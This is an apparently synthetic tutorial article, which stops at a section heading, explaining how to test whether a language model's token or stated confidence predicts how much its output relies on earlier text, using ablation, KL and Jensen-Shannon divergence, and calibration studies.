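# Does a language model's confidence show how much it relied on earlier context?

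## What confidence and context reliance mean

A language model is a computer program that takes in some text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. When people call a model confident, they often mean that one word has most of that probability. How much the prediction depended on text further back is a different matter, as two unfinished sentences show:

> Ottoline Brandt posted the parcel on a Monday, and when it came back three weeks later, torn and soaked, the sender's name on the label still read Ottoline

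> The insurers went over the wreck with a fine-tooth

A good model puts nearly all its probability on "Brandt" in the parcel sentence and on "comb" in the insurance one, but only the name depends on the distant text. If we delete everything up to "Monday" from the parcel sentence, the surname could be anything. If we delete "The insurers went over the wreck" from the insurance sentence, the next word is still "comb", because almost nothing else follows "fine-tooth" in English.

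So high confidence can go with heavy reliance on earlier text or with hardly any. This doesn't tell us whether, over many thousands of ordinary words, confidence tends to rise with reliance, fall with it, or do neither. If there is a dependable pattern, anyone can estimate reliance from the confidence the model already reports. Otherwise, they have to remove earlier text and measure the effect.

### Tokens, probabilities and entropy

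Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens are roughly words, but words in other languages break into more pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show a 12-word German title that becomes 27 tokens. An unusual surname like "Brandt" may also take two tokens, in which case the prediction to watch is the one for the first token.

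The text so far is the context. From it the model computes one raw score, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Vocabularies are large, from 33,000 to 152,000 tokens in the models that *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) covers. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding ten to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. The exponential is always positive, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero, though many get very close.

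The full list of probabilities is called the next-token distribution. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, after "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the program picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the context and computes a new distribution. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77.

A token confidence score boils such a distribution down to one number. The simplest is the probability of the top token, here 0.44. Another is based on entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is:

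$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

If those four words were the whole vocabulary, the entropy would be 1.21 nats, not far below the 1.39 for four equally likely words. If "all" had a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy would be 0.17 nats. Low entropy means high token confidence, so people who want a score that rises with confidence use the negative of the entropy. Entropy is in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Some papers, including *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of confidence in machine translation, use base 2 instead, which gives entropy in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

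### Taking text away and measuring the shift

An ablation tests the causal effect of part of the input by removing, masking or replacing it while holding the rest fixed. *IHDec* (2026), which deals with conflicting instructions in long conversations, defines a part of the prompt as influential if removing it shifts the model's output distribution. Context reliance is the size of that shift. The full distribution, $p$, is the next-token distribution with the whole input in place, and the ablated distribution, $q$, is the next-token distribution after the ablation.

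A claim that a prediction "relied on context" has no definite meaning unless it specifies which part of the context. The prediction of "comb" hardly depends on the mention of the insurers, but it depends heavily on "fine-tooth", and an ablation that removed "fine-tooth" would show this.

The test is harder to apply to more than one token, because the outputs with and without context can diverge. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from English-to-French translation. With the preceding sentences, the model writes "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?", using the feminine "they". Without them, it would write "Ils sont à l'hôtel?". The outputs differ from the first word, and comparing them position by position after that isn't meaningful because each prediction follows a different text. Sarti and colleagues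 therefore have the model score "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" in both settings.

The usual name for this is teacher forcing, a term from model training. In lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), it means always giving the model the correct history and ignoring its prediction from the previous step. In an ablation, teacher forcing keeps the continuation the same, so the missing context is the only difference.

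That leaves the size of the shift. One could just note how far the probability of "Brandt" falls, but that throws away whatever happens among the other tokens. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, takes in the whole distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \| q)$ compares the model's next-token distribution with the context, $p$, to its distribution without the context, $q$. It is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over all tokens, weighting each token by its probability under $p$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. It is how much more surprising tokens drawn from $p$ are, on average, to someone who expects $q$ than to someone who expects $p$. The entropy of $p$ is one term in the divergence, but the other term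 depends on $q$, which is known only after running the model without the context.

Some invented numbers show the scale. Suppose both sentences give their expected word a probability of 0.95. After the deletion "Brandt" falls to 0.001, one surname among very many, while "comb" slips to 0.93. Lump all other tokens together as "something else", and the arithmetic gives:

| | "Brandt" | "comb" |
|---|---|---|
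| Probability in the full distribution | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability in the ablated distribution | 0.001 | 0.93 |
| KL(p‖q), nats | 6.36 | 0.003 |
| KL(q‖p), nats | 2.98 | 0.004 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, nats | 0.59 | 0.001 |

The top row is the same for both words, so any score that uses only the top probability is also the same for both, even though their KL shifts differ by a factor of well over a thousand.

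KL divergence is asymmetric, so swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the value for "Brandt" from 6.36 to 2.98. KL(p‖q) weights each token by its probability in the full distribution, so it is large when the full text makes a word near-certain and the cut text makes it near-impossible. KL(q‖p) weights each token by its probability in the ablated distribution, which gives "Brandt" very little, and most of its total comes from all the other surnames that the full text ruled out.

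The Jensen-Shannon divergence, JSD for short, avoids the choice of direction. It compares each distribution with their midpoint $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$ and averages:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m)$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is symmetric and can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats. *IHDec* argues for it on the grounds that ablation has no built-in direction, and that KL becomes infinite when the ablated distribution gives zero probability to a token that the full one supports. Infinite values are mostly a theoretical worry, because softmax does not produce exact zeros unless rounding or a cut-off introduces them, but a few tokens that go from likely to nearly impossible can produce very large values that dominate an average. The argument about direction seems weaker. The model actually received the full text, which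 is a decent reason to weight by $p$, and Sarti and colleagues also put the with-context distribution first in their formula. Both measures are in use, and the same event can have a KL of 6.36 and a JSD of 0.59.

### Token confidence, verbalized confidence and reliance reports

Everything so far concerns token confidence, a number computed from the next-token distribution. Verbalized confidence is the number or phrase a model writes when asked how sure it is of an answer, such as "80%" or "fairly certain". Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, make the same distinction between implicit confidence, which researchers infer from token likelihoods, and explicit confidence, which the model puts into words.

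*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports both a token score and a verbalized score on one task. The token score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which the researchers compute in a teacher-forced pass over the finished text. For the verbalized score, they add a field to the form that the model fills in and describe it to the model as the probability that its answer is correct. The extra field changes what the model writes, so the verbalized score needs a separate run, which produces its own answers.

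A verbalized number also consists of tokens, so it is easy to confuse the number with the probability the model gave to writing it. *ConfTuner*, a 2025 method for training models to state their confidence, works with the model's probability distribution over the confidence tokens 0 to 100. A model might write "80" when "80" had a probability of only 0.3 and "85" and "90" were close behind. Its token confidence in the numeral would be 0.3, while its verbalized confidence in the answer would be 80.

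Neither figure refers to the context. A reliance report is a model's statement about whether its output depended on a given part of the text. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, get such reports by marking one earlier word and asking the model, yes or no, whether deleting it would change the next word. In the parcel sentence, a researcher would mark the first "Brandt" and ask whether deleting it would change the second. A reliance report is a claim about cause and effect, so an ablation can test whether it is true.

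Verbalized confidence and reliance reports are answers the model gives in words when someone asks. Token confidence is a measurement based on the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, so it would still be a different kind of evidence from a verbal report even if the two usually agreed.

The term "self-reported confidence" can obscure whether a model stated its confidence or researchers calculated it from the model's outputs. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) uses the term only for the number the model writes, and warns that this number may not reflect the token-level distribution. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to verbalized confidence, agreement between repeated answers, and P(True), which is the probability of the token "true" when the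 model is asked whether its answer is true. Steyvers and Peters classify P(True) as implicit confidence. *When to Trust Context* (2025) uses "self-confidence" for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which is calculated without asking the model about its confidence. So when someone claims that "self-reported confidence" tracks reliance on context, the first thing to check is whether the model was the one reporting it.

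None of these quantities is the same as correctness. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the rate of correct answers, so three quarters of the answers given 75% confidence should be correct. A score could be perfectly calibrated without indicating how much the model relied on context. A model may correctly predict "Brandt" by copying the name from earlier text and "comb" by using an idiom learned in training, but calibration counts both predictions only as correct.

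### Why a shortcut is tempting, and what would make it work

Token confidence takes little extra computation, because the model already computes the next-token distribution to write the next token. The score in *The First Token Knows* (2026), for example, comes from a single ordinary run, with no repeated sampling or second model. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* points out that closed commercial models also often return token probabilities, along with a short list of the top candidates from which a user can estimate the entropy.

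Ablation takes far more computation than measuring confidence, because each change to the input needs another forward pass, meaning another run of the network over the text. Leave-one-out ablation removes one word at a time and measures each effect separately. According to Jiang and colleagues, testing every generated word against every word before it takes a number of evaluations that grows with the square of the length. For 1,000 words, that is 499,500 pairs. One pass over a text with a word deleted gives new distributions at all the later positions, so some evaluations can share a pass, but that still leaves about a thousand extra passes, where confidence needs none. Removing pairs of words or whole sentences as well adds more.

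Whether the cheap number can stand in for the expensive one depends on how the two move together. The standard summary is a correlation coefficient. At each of many token positions $t$, record the token confidence $c_t$ and the KL shift $d_t$, write $\bar{c}$ and $\bar{d}$ for their averages, and compute

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (c_t - \bar{c})(d_t - \bar{d})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (c_t - \bar{c})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (d_t - \bar{d})^2}}$$

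Pearson's correlation lies between −1 and 1. Its numerator grows when above-average confidence comes with above-average shifts, and it shrinks or goes negative when one is above average and the other below. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of raw values, so a few very large shifts cannot dominate the result.

A positive relation would mean that the model tends to rely more on the removed text when it is more confident, so many of its confident predictions would be like "Brandt". With a negative relation, the confident predictions would mostly be like "comb", and low confidence would indicate reliance on distant text. Measuring confidence with entropy instead of the top probability normally reverses the sign, even though the model is the same, because entropy tends to fall as the top probability rises. This is one reason to check which score a paper used before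 comparing its sign with another paper's.

A correlation $r$ near zero would mean that confidence and the shift have little or no linear relationship. Confidence could still help predict the shift. For example, $r$ could be near zero if the shifts were large at very high and very low confidence but small in between.

Even if $r$ is clearly nonzero, confidence may not predict the shifts well enough to replace an ablation. When $r$ is 0.5, a straight-line prediction from confidence accounts for a quarter of the variation in the shifts, since the share is $r^2$. That could help in deciding which thousand tokens to ablate first, but it would be weak evidence that this particular "Brandt" came from the top of the page.

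## Choosing and recording a confidence score

To correlate confidence with reliance, we need one confidence score for each token. We can calculate several from the same next-token distribution, and they sometimes rank the confidence of two predictions differently.

### Scores for a single token

A third score, besides the top probability and the entropy, is the margin, which is the top probability minus the second largest. The table compares the three scores on three distributions. The first is for Jurafsky and Martin's "So long and thanks for", and the other two are invented. After "She fell asleep on the", "sofa" has a probability of 0.48, "couch" 0.47 and "chair" 0.05. After "The winning raffle ticket was number", one number has a probability of 0.12 and 88 others have 0.01 each.

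| | "thanks for" | "asleep on the" | "ticket was number" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Margin | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Entropy, nats | 1.21 | 0.86 | 4.31 |

All three scores understate the confidence in the second sentence, where there is little doubt about what she fell asleep on. Counting "sofa" and "couch" as one outcome would give a top probability of 0.95 and an entropy of 0.20 nats. The margin is the worst of the three. It ranks this sentence last, and it doesn't distinguish the raffle from "thanks for" because it uses only the top two probabilities.

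The usual way to handle synonyms is semantic entropy. A researcher samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and computes the entropy over the groups. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) explains that with five samples, the result ranges from 0 bits, when all five agree, to 2.32 bits, when no two do. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that ordinary pretraining should leave a model calibrated over these groups. It also predicts that this calibration can break if the model is later trained with reinforcement learning or writes out its reasoning before it answers. Semantic entropy suits whole answers better than single tokens, and repeated sampling adds computation, which removes much of the advantage of using confidence as a shortcut.

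The chosen-token probability is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the text. It equals the top probability if the program always picks the top token, as it does in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026). Under teacher forcing, where the text is fixed in advance, the two can differ widely. If a model puts 0.97 on "comb" and the text reads "fine-tooth saw", the chosen-token probability for "saw" might be 0.001 even though the model was nearly certain of "comb". This score measures how well the text matched the prediction, so using it as confidence in an ablation study will count every surprising word as an unconfident prediction.

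Entropy can be badly underestimated when only a short list of top candidates is available. Suppose a model gives "Brandt" a probability of 0.5 and 500 other surnames 0.001 each. The entropy is 3.80 nats. The top five tokens alone give 0.37 nats, or 0.06 if their probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Most of the entropy comes from the 500 other surnames, and the short list leaves out all but four of them.

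### Scores for a whole answer

For an answer of $T$ tokens, the common choice is the average log-probability of the tokens $x_t$ that the answer contains:

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t(x_t)$$

The exponential of the average token log-probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so an average of −0.05 corresponds to about 0.95 per token. Multiplying the probabilities instead gives the probability of the whole string, which shrinks with every added token and makes long answers look uncertain.

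Averaging can hide low confidence in the one token that matters. If a 20-token answer has 19 tokens at probability 0.99 and a surname at 0.05, the geometric mean is still 0.85. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* therefore keeps the lowest log-probability in the answer as a check. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, uses the highest entropy among the intermediate numbers that a model computes. Reliance on earlier context can also be confined to a single token, as it is with "Brandt", so a study of reliance should keep the per-token values and average only at the end, if at all.

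Verbalized confidence looks simpler because the number is already in the output. It is also the only one of these scores available to users when a provider withholds token probabilities. How it compares with the token score of the same answer depends heavily on how one measures the token score.

### The same answer after different prompts

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested each of five chat models on four question sets: TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from the developers of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Each model gave a short answer and a probability that it was correct. The researchers then kept the answer, the stated probability and the correctness verdict fixed, and computed the answer's token score after different prompts. These included the bare question followed by "Answer:" and the original prompt,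 which had asked for a best guess and a probability.

The same answers had a mean token score of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt.

Kim and Kang judged the scores by expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC. ECE sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, with 0.5 for guessing. The verbalized score had an AUROC of 0.702. The token score's AUROC was lower after the bare question, at 0.568, and higher after the original prompt, at 0.757. Changing the prompt moved the ECE gap between the two scores by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the average gap after the bare question, 0.304. Under each metric, the prompt clearly changed which score was better in 8 of the 20 combinations.

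Most of this came from telling the model to give only a short guess. Moving "Answer:" from the question to the start of the reply made little difference. The instruction probably matters because chat models tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence, which leaves little probability for a reply that starts with the name. The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. It was weaker and less consistent in base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions.

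The choice of answer string matters too. Some studies score the dataset's reference answer when they should score the model's own. After the original prompt, this substitution lowered the mean token score from 0.732 to 0.273 but raised the AUROC to 0.783. The mistake makes the token score look better because the reference answer contains information about what was right. Using the first token's probability instead of the geometric mean had a smaller effect, changing the gap in ECE by 0.05 to 0.06.

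Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is worded. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers, the models gave 0.114 more confidence to the standard form of a correct TriviaQA answer than to an equally correct listed alias. They gave only 0.056 more confidence to a correct answer than to a plausible wrong answer from another model.

A token score depends on both the answer and the text before it. In an ablation study, the confidence score has to come from the same run as the full distribution $p$, with the same prompt, including the chat formatting. If the confidence score came from one prompt and the KL shift from another, they would describe two different predictions.

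### How well stated and computed confidence agree

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on ten tasks. Their main measure was the correlation between the token score and the stated score, regardless of whether the answers were correct. On the eight classification tasks, the token score was the probability of the selected option among the allowed options, and the stated score was a number from 0 to 10. Across individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135, so one score accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

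| | Correlation | Distance between scores | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.081 | 0.274 | 0.261 |
| Mistral | 0.137 | 0.259 | 0.219 |
| Qwen | 0.180 | 0.218 | 0.186 |
| Base models | 0.118 | 0.241 | 0.191 |
| Instruction-tuned models | 0.172 | 0.271 | 0.287 |

The family rows come from representative base models, and the last two rows come from a separate comparison. Qwen did better than Llama on all three measures, while the difference in correlation between Mistral and Qwen could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The family ranking deserves little weight. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the correlation fell from 0.340 to 0.218, a larger difference than the one between Llama and Qwen.

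Instruction tuning raised the correlation slightly, though the increase just missed significance (p = 0.054), and it made the stated scores clearly worse calibrated. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to the spread of the scores. If a model answers 9 nearly every time, its stated score can track very little. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen base models, the standard deviation of the stated scores fell from 1.23 to 0.71 between the two versions, which fits the drop in correlation. However, more spread went with a larger distance between the two scores, so it doesn't make the stated scores accurate.

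Criticism, praise and irrelevant remarks also raised stated confidence and weakened its link to the token score.

The two studies seem to conflict on how much the prompt matters. Zhang and colleagues found that dropping the request for a confidence rating barely changed the token probabilities, while Kim and Kang found that the prompt had large effects. The answer format probably explains most of the difference. Zhang and colleagues had the models pick from fixed options, and when Kim and Kang switched to multiple choice, the effect on ECE nearly vanished for four of their five models, though it stayed large for Qwen3.5-9B. Even with free-text answers, asking for a probability mattered much less than telling the model to be brief.

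Neither study tests the effect of removing earlier text, so these figures measure how closely two kinds of confidence agree and don't show whether either one correlates with reliance on that text.

### Where the stated number comes from

Agreement this weak suggests that the stated number is more than a noisy copy of the token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) looks for the source of that number inside the network, mostly in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, on trivia questions. The prompt contained the question, the model's answer, a line break and some text ending in a colon, after which the model stated its confidence. If the model worked out its confidence only at the colon, it would have to draw on the question and answer at that point, but if it did so earlier, a stored result should exist somewhere between the answer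 and the colon.

Researchers found a recorded confidence score at the line break just after the model's answer. Activations are the internal numbers a network computes at each token. When the researchers copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying the activations at the next token had no such effect.

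They then cut connections between positions. Stopping the colon from drawing on the question and answer changed the stated number in about 10% of cases, no more than a control did. With a short prompt, stopping the colon from drawing on the line break changed the number in up to 21% of cases. Cutting the line break off from the answer also had an effect, in earlier layers. So the information seems to pass from the answer to the line break, where the model stores it, and then to the colon. With longer prompts, it may take a less direct route through the words in between.

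The cached signal also contained more information than the token probabilities. Six measures based on log-probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. This comparison somewhat favors the activations, because they consist of thousands of numbers. The copying experiment is stronger evidence. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the signal as an assessment of how well the answer fits the question. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with some differences, in a reasoning model, Magistral Small. An assessment of fit need not include information about which earlier words the answer depended on, as a reliance report would.

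### Acting on confidence

Models also act on these signals. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then repeated them with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions in the second round. Its token confidence from the first round, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions, predicted when it would abstain. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was about 77%. Adding question difficulty to a statistical model that already included confidence improved the predictions only slightly.

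To test causation, the researchers added a confidence direction to Gemma 3 27B's activations. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence, compared with 28.2% with no push. This difference is a little less impressive than it looks because the researchers built the direction from the gap between the model's best answer and the option to abstain, so it was likely to affect abstention whatever else it did. The first-round result avoids this problem because they measured confidence before the model had the option to abstain, but it is a correlation.

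In all four models analysed, stated confidence and token confidence each helped predict abstention after controlling for the other. The correlation between them was only about 0.3 to 0.4. This is a good reason to log both rather than treat either one alone as the model's confidence.

### Neurons that change confidence

Token confidence can change even when the model's predictions barely do. The simplest case is temperature, which divides all the logits by a constant before the softmax. At a temperature of 1, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.67. At a temperature of 2, the top probability drops to 0.51 and the entropy rises from 0.83 to 1.02 nats, but the tokens stay in the same order.

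Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, showed how some neurons, the individual units of a network, do something similar inside the model. These entropy neurons are in the last layer and have unusually large weights in most of the models studied, but they write almost entirely in directions that the final step doesn't use to compute the logits. Just before that step, a layer normalization divides the network's internal state by its overall size. An entropy neuron makes the state bigger in an unused direction, so the division shrinks the parts that affect the logits. All the logits then shrink together, which flattens the distribution and leaves its ranking nearly unchanged.

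The researchers found such neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. They also found token frequency neurons, which change confidence by moving the distribution towards or away from overall word frequencies. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) supports the explanation for entropy neurons. When GPT-2 models were retrained to run without layer normalization, their entropy neurons became inactive, as expected if these neurons work through normalization.

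These neurons change confidence through a mechanism that treats all tokens alike, but context can help activate them. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each repeated once. The model can copy during the repeat, so its confidence rises sharply. When they held one entropy neuron at its average level from the first pass, entropy fell by up to 70% further. The neuron had been limiting the model's confidence, and the parts of the network that detect repetition were helping to activate it.

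Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested prompts that contradict what a model learned in training, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". Disabling the entropy neurons made models copy the false statement slightly more often. In Phi-1.5, among cases where the model had given neither the learned nor the copied answer, 2.5% switched to copying, against 0.3% when the researchers disabled random neurons instead. So earlier text can change a model's confidence while barely changing its prediction.

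Entropy neurons don't seem to account for the difference between base and instruction-tuned models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, in both.

### What to log

The main score should be the top probability or the entropy, and researchers should choose it before looking at the KL shifts. If they choose from half a dozen scores afterwards, at least one is likely to show a correlation by chance. Saving the other scores as well takes almost no extra effort.

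| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| For each token: position, token ID and exact text | Lines up the full and ablated runs |
| For each token: log-probability and rank of the chosen token | Separates a surprising text from an unsure model |
| For each token: the top two tokens and their probabilities | Gives the top probability and margin, and exposes some synonyms |
| For each token: entropy over the whole vocabulary, in nats | Avoids the short-list error |
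| For each run: full prompt with chat formatting, and where the answer starts | The same answer can score 0.149 or 0.732 |
| For each run: model version, temperature, numerical precision and batch size | Any of these can change the probabilities |
| For each stated confidence: the request, the scale and the raw reply | Allows a check on how the software read the number |

Batch size can affect confidence scores. Kim and Kang had to score Qwen3.5-9B one input at a time because its token scores changed with padding, the filler that makes inputs in a batch equally long. They also recorded whether a space precedes the answer, since that can change its first token.

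Computing the KL shift requires the whole distribution $p$, which takes a lot of storage. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens and four bytes per number, one position takes about 0.6 megabytes and a 1,000-token text takes about 600 megabytes. It is easier to run the full and ablated versions together, compute the shift at each position, and save the summaries, plus complete distributions for a small sample as a check.

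## Measuring reliance by removing earlier tokens

The KL shift takes at least one run beyond the ordinary one, on a text with something missing. The basic procedure is short:

1. Fix the text. It can be a human-written document or something the model wrote earlier. Convert it to tokens once and keep the list.
2. Pick the target positions, meaning the tokens whose predictions the study will test.
3. Run the model over the full text and store the distribution $p$ at every target, along with the confidence score.
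4. Ablate one unit of the text before a target, such as a word.
5. Run the model again under teacher forcing, with everything else up to the target unchanged, and store the new distribution $q$.
6. Compute KL(p‖q).
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for the other units and combine the results into one number for the target.

The two runs are easy to misalign. Deleting a two-token word moves every later token two places earlier, and a program that ignores this will compare predictions for different words and report very large shifts everywhere. A poor choice in step 4 or step 7 is harder to spot, because it can make a prediction that depends completely on the earlier text look independent of it.

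### Where the method comes from

One origin of the method is context length probing, which Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, built around a simple question: how does a prediction change as the model sees more of the text before it? If $q_c$ is the distribution given only the last $c$ tokens, the shift from losing everything earlier is

$$D_c = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_c)$$

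The score for a single earlier token is the drop in this shift when the window grows just enough to include it:

$$\Delta_c = D_{c-1} - D_c$$

In one of their examples, the text reads "mortally afraid of" and the next word is "birds". The shift fell sharply when the window was long enough to include "owl".

The other origin is PECoRe, a framework in which Sarti and colleagues compared translations made with and without the preceding sentences. Its first step labels a translated token context-sensitive if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average for that example. They tested several scores against French translations in which people had marked the pronouns and ambiguous words that depend on context. KL divergence did at least as well as scores based only on the chosen token's probability.

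They also found that models often chose correctly without needing the context. On one test set, their largest bilingual model picked the right pronoun in 83% of translations. In 58% of all translations, it was right only when it had the context. That leaves 25% where it would have been right anyway, for instance because it defaults to the masculine.

The method found errors in ordinary Wikipedia text that people would be unlikely to think of testing for. One model translated a sports score of 26-00 as "26:00", apparently because the previous sentence gave a starting time of 10:00.

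The one-standard-deviation rule is fine for finding candidates to inspect, but its threshold is relative to each sentence, so it will flag something in nearly every sentence, including those where the context hardly matters. A study of correlations should therefore keep the raw shifts.

### Choosing the unit

Removing single tokens gives the finest detail, but if "Brandt" takes two tokens, the model may recover the name from the one that remains. Removing whole words avoids this. Removing whole sentences takes fewer runs and leaves the grammar intact, but it doesn't show which word mattered.

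Some sentences also do more than supply information. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that removing the question from a prompt disrupts the output regardless of the evidence, so an ablation can attribute the output almost entirely to the question even when the answer came from a document earlier in the prompt.

The coarsest option is to remove everything before a window of recent tokens, such as the last 32. This takes one run per target and tests whether any of the distant text mattered, but not which part.

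### Choosing how to remove it

Deleting a token is the obvious way to remove it, and reliance reports usually concern deletion. But deletion shifts the position of every later token, so, as Jiang and colleagues note, it mixes the effect of losing the word with the effect of changed positions. It can also leave the text ungrammatical, which may also affect the model's output.

A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens at each position. Attention masking blocks access to chosen tokens without changing any token's position, which is why Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it to simulate shorter texts in *Short-Context Dominance*. To remove a word completely, the mask has to apply in every layer and to every later position. If it applies only to the target position, information about the word can still reach the target through the words in between.

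Zeroing the cache has this problem. As a model reads, each layer stores a key and a value for every token. The key helps determine how much later tokens attend to that token, and the value carries the information they receive from it. Setting both to zero after the model has read the prompt removes the token's direct contribution, but the model has already used the token to process later prompt tokens. *KV-Repurpose* (2026), a study of cache reuse, shows that information from removed tokens can survive in the cache of later ones. The researchers gave a model a name followed by a passage and kept only the passage's cache. When they reused that cache and asked for the name, the model produced it for 35 of 100 names.

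Zeroing a token's key also differs from masking it. The token gets an attention score of zero, and since $e^0 = 1$, it still receives a share of the attention. This may matter less in practice than the math suggests. Jiang and colleagues searched for influential prompt words using both deletion and zeroing, and the two methods selected the same word on 90.3% of questions for one model and 92.0% for another. These figures only measure agreement on the word selected after filtering, so the sizes of the shifts could still differ.

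Replacement keeps the text's length and grammar, but it can add false information. If "Keller" replaces "Brandt" at the start of the parcel sentence, the model will predict "Keller" at the end. Suppose this lowers the probability of "Brandt" to 0.0001, compared with 0.001 after deletion. With all other tokens grouped together as before, the KL shift rises from 6.36 to 8.55 nats. Both edits remove the same fact, so the extra 2.19 nats come from the misleading new name.

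Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. They studied parts of a network rather than words in a text, but the size of the spoofing effect calls for caution. In GPT-2 Small, they replaced each part's output with the constant that did the least damage. They reasoned that any further damage from another uninformative replacement must be due to spoofing. For the median part, the constant did only 11.1% as much damage as replacing the output with zero, and 17.7% as much as substituting a value from a random other input.

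A false replacement can still be the right way to test whether a model used its context. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether models given retrieved passages use them to answer. They changed a value, usually a date, throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, while one that repeated the true value had answered from memory.

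Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value for 220 answers without any passages, so deleting the passages would not have changed those values. But when given passages edited to contain a false value, it gave that value in 191 of the 220 cases. Context reliance here means whether the model needs the text to produce its answer, which is what deletion measures. Replacement measures whether the model will follow the text.

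The result also depends on how wrong the replacement is. Qwen2.5-7B gave the date it had memorized in 4.6% of cases when the replacement was 2 to 5 years off, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. The larger Qwen2.5-14B often detected the edit, and in about a quarter of the records its answer included both dates and disputed the source.

Masking looks like the best default for removing single words, because it keeps the other words in their positions and adds no new content. But models are rarely trained on text with gaps, so masking isn't perfectly neutral, and it makes sense to repeat part of the study with deletion.

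### Choosing the measure

Besides KL divergence in either direction and JSD, a study can use a cheaper measure, the change in the log-probability of the token $x$ that actually comes next:

$$s = \log p(x) - \log q(x)$$

KL(p‖q) is the average of $s$ over tokens drawn from $p$. So if the model wrote the text by sampling from its own unmodified distribution, $s$ is a noisy one-token estimate of the KL shift. With human-written text, $s$ may not estimate that shift at all. If a person wrote "fine-tooth saw", $s$ measures how the context changed the probability of "saw", which gives little information about how it changed the probability of "comb".

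The log-probability change is negative when removing text makes the next token more likely. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets negative values to zero for one of its scores, while Jiang and colleagues ignore the sign when they score whole responses. Setting negative values to zero hides misleading context, even though the model relied on it just as much.

JSD can stand for Jensen-Shannon divergence or Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence. Vakilian and colleagues use it for the distance, so their threshold of 0.2 corresponds to a divergence of 0.04.

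### What leave-one-out misses

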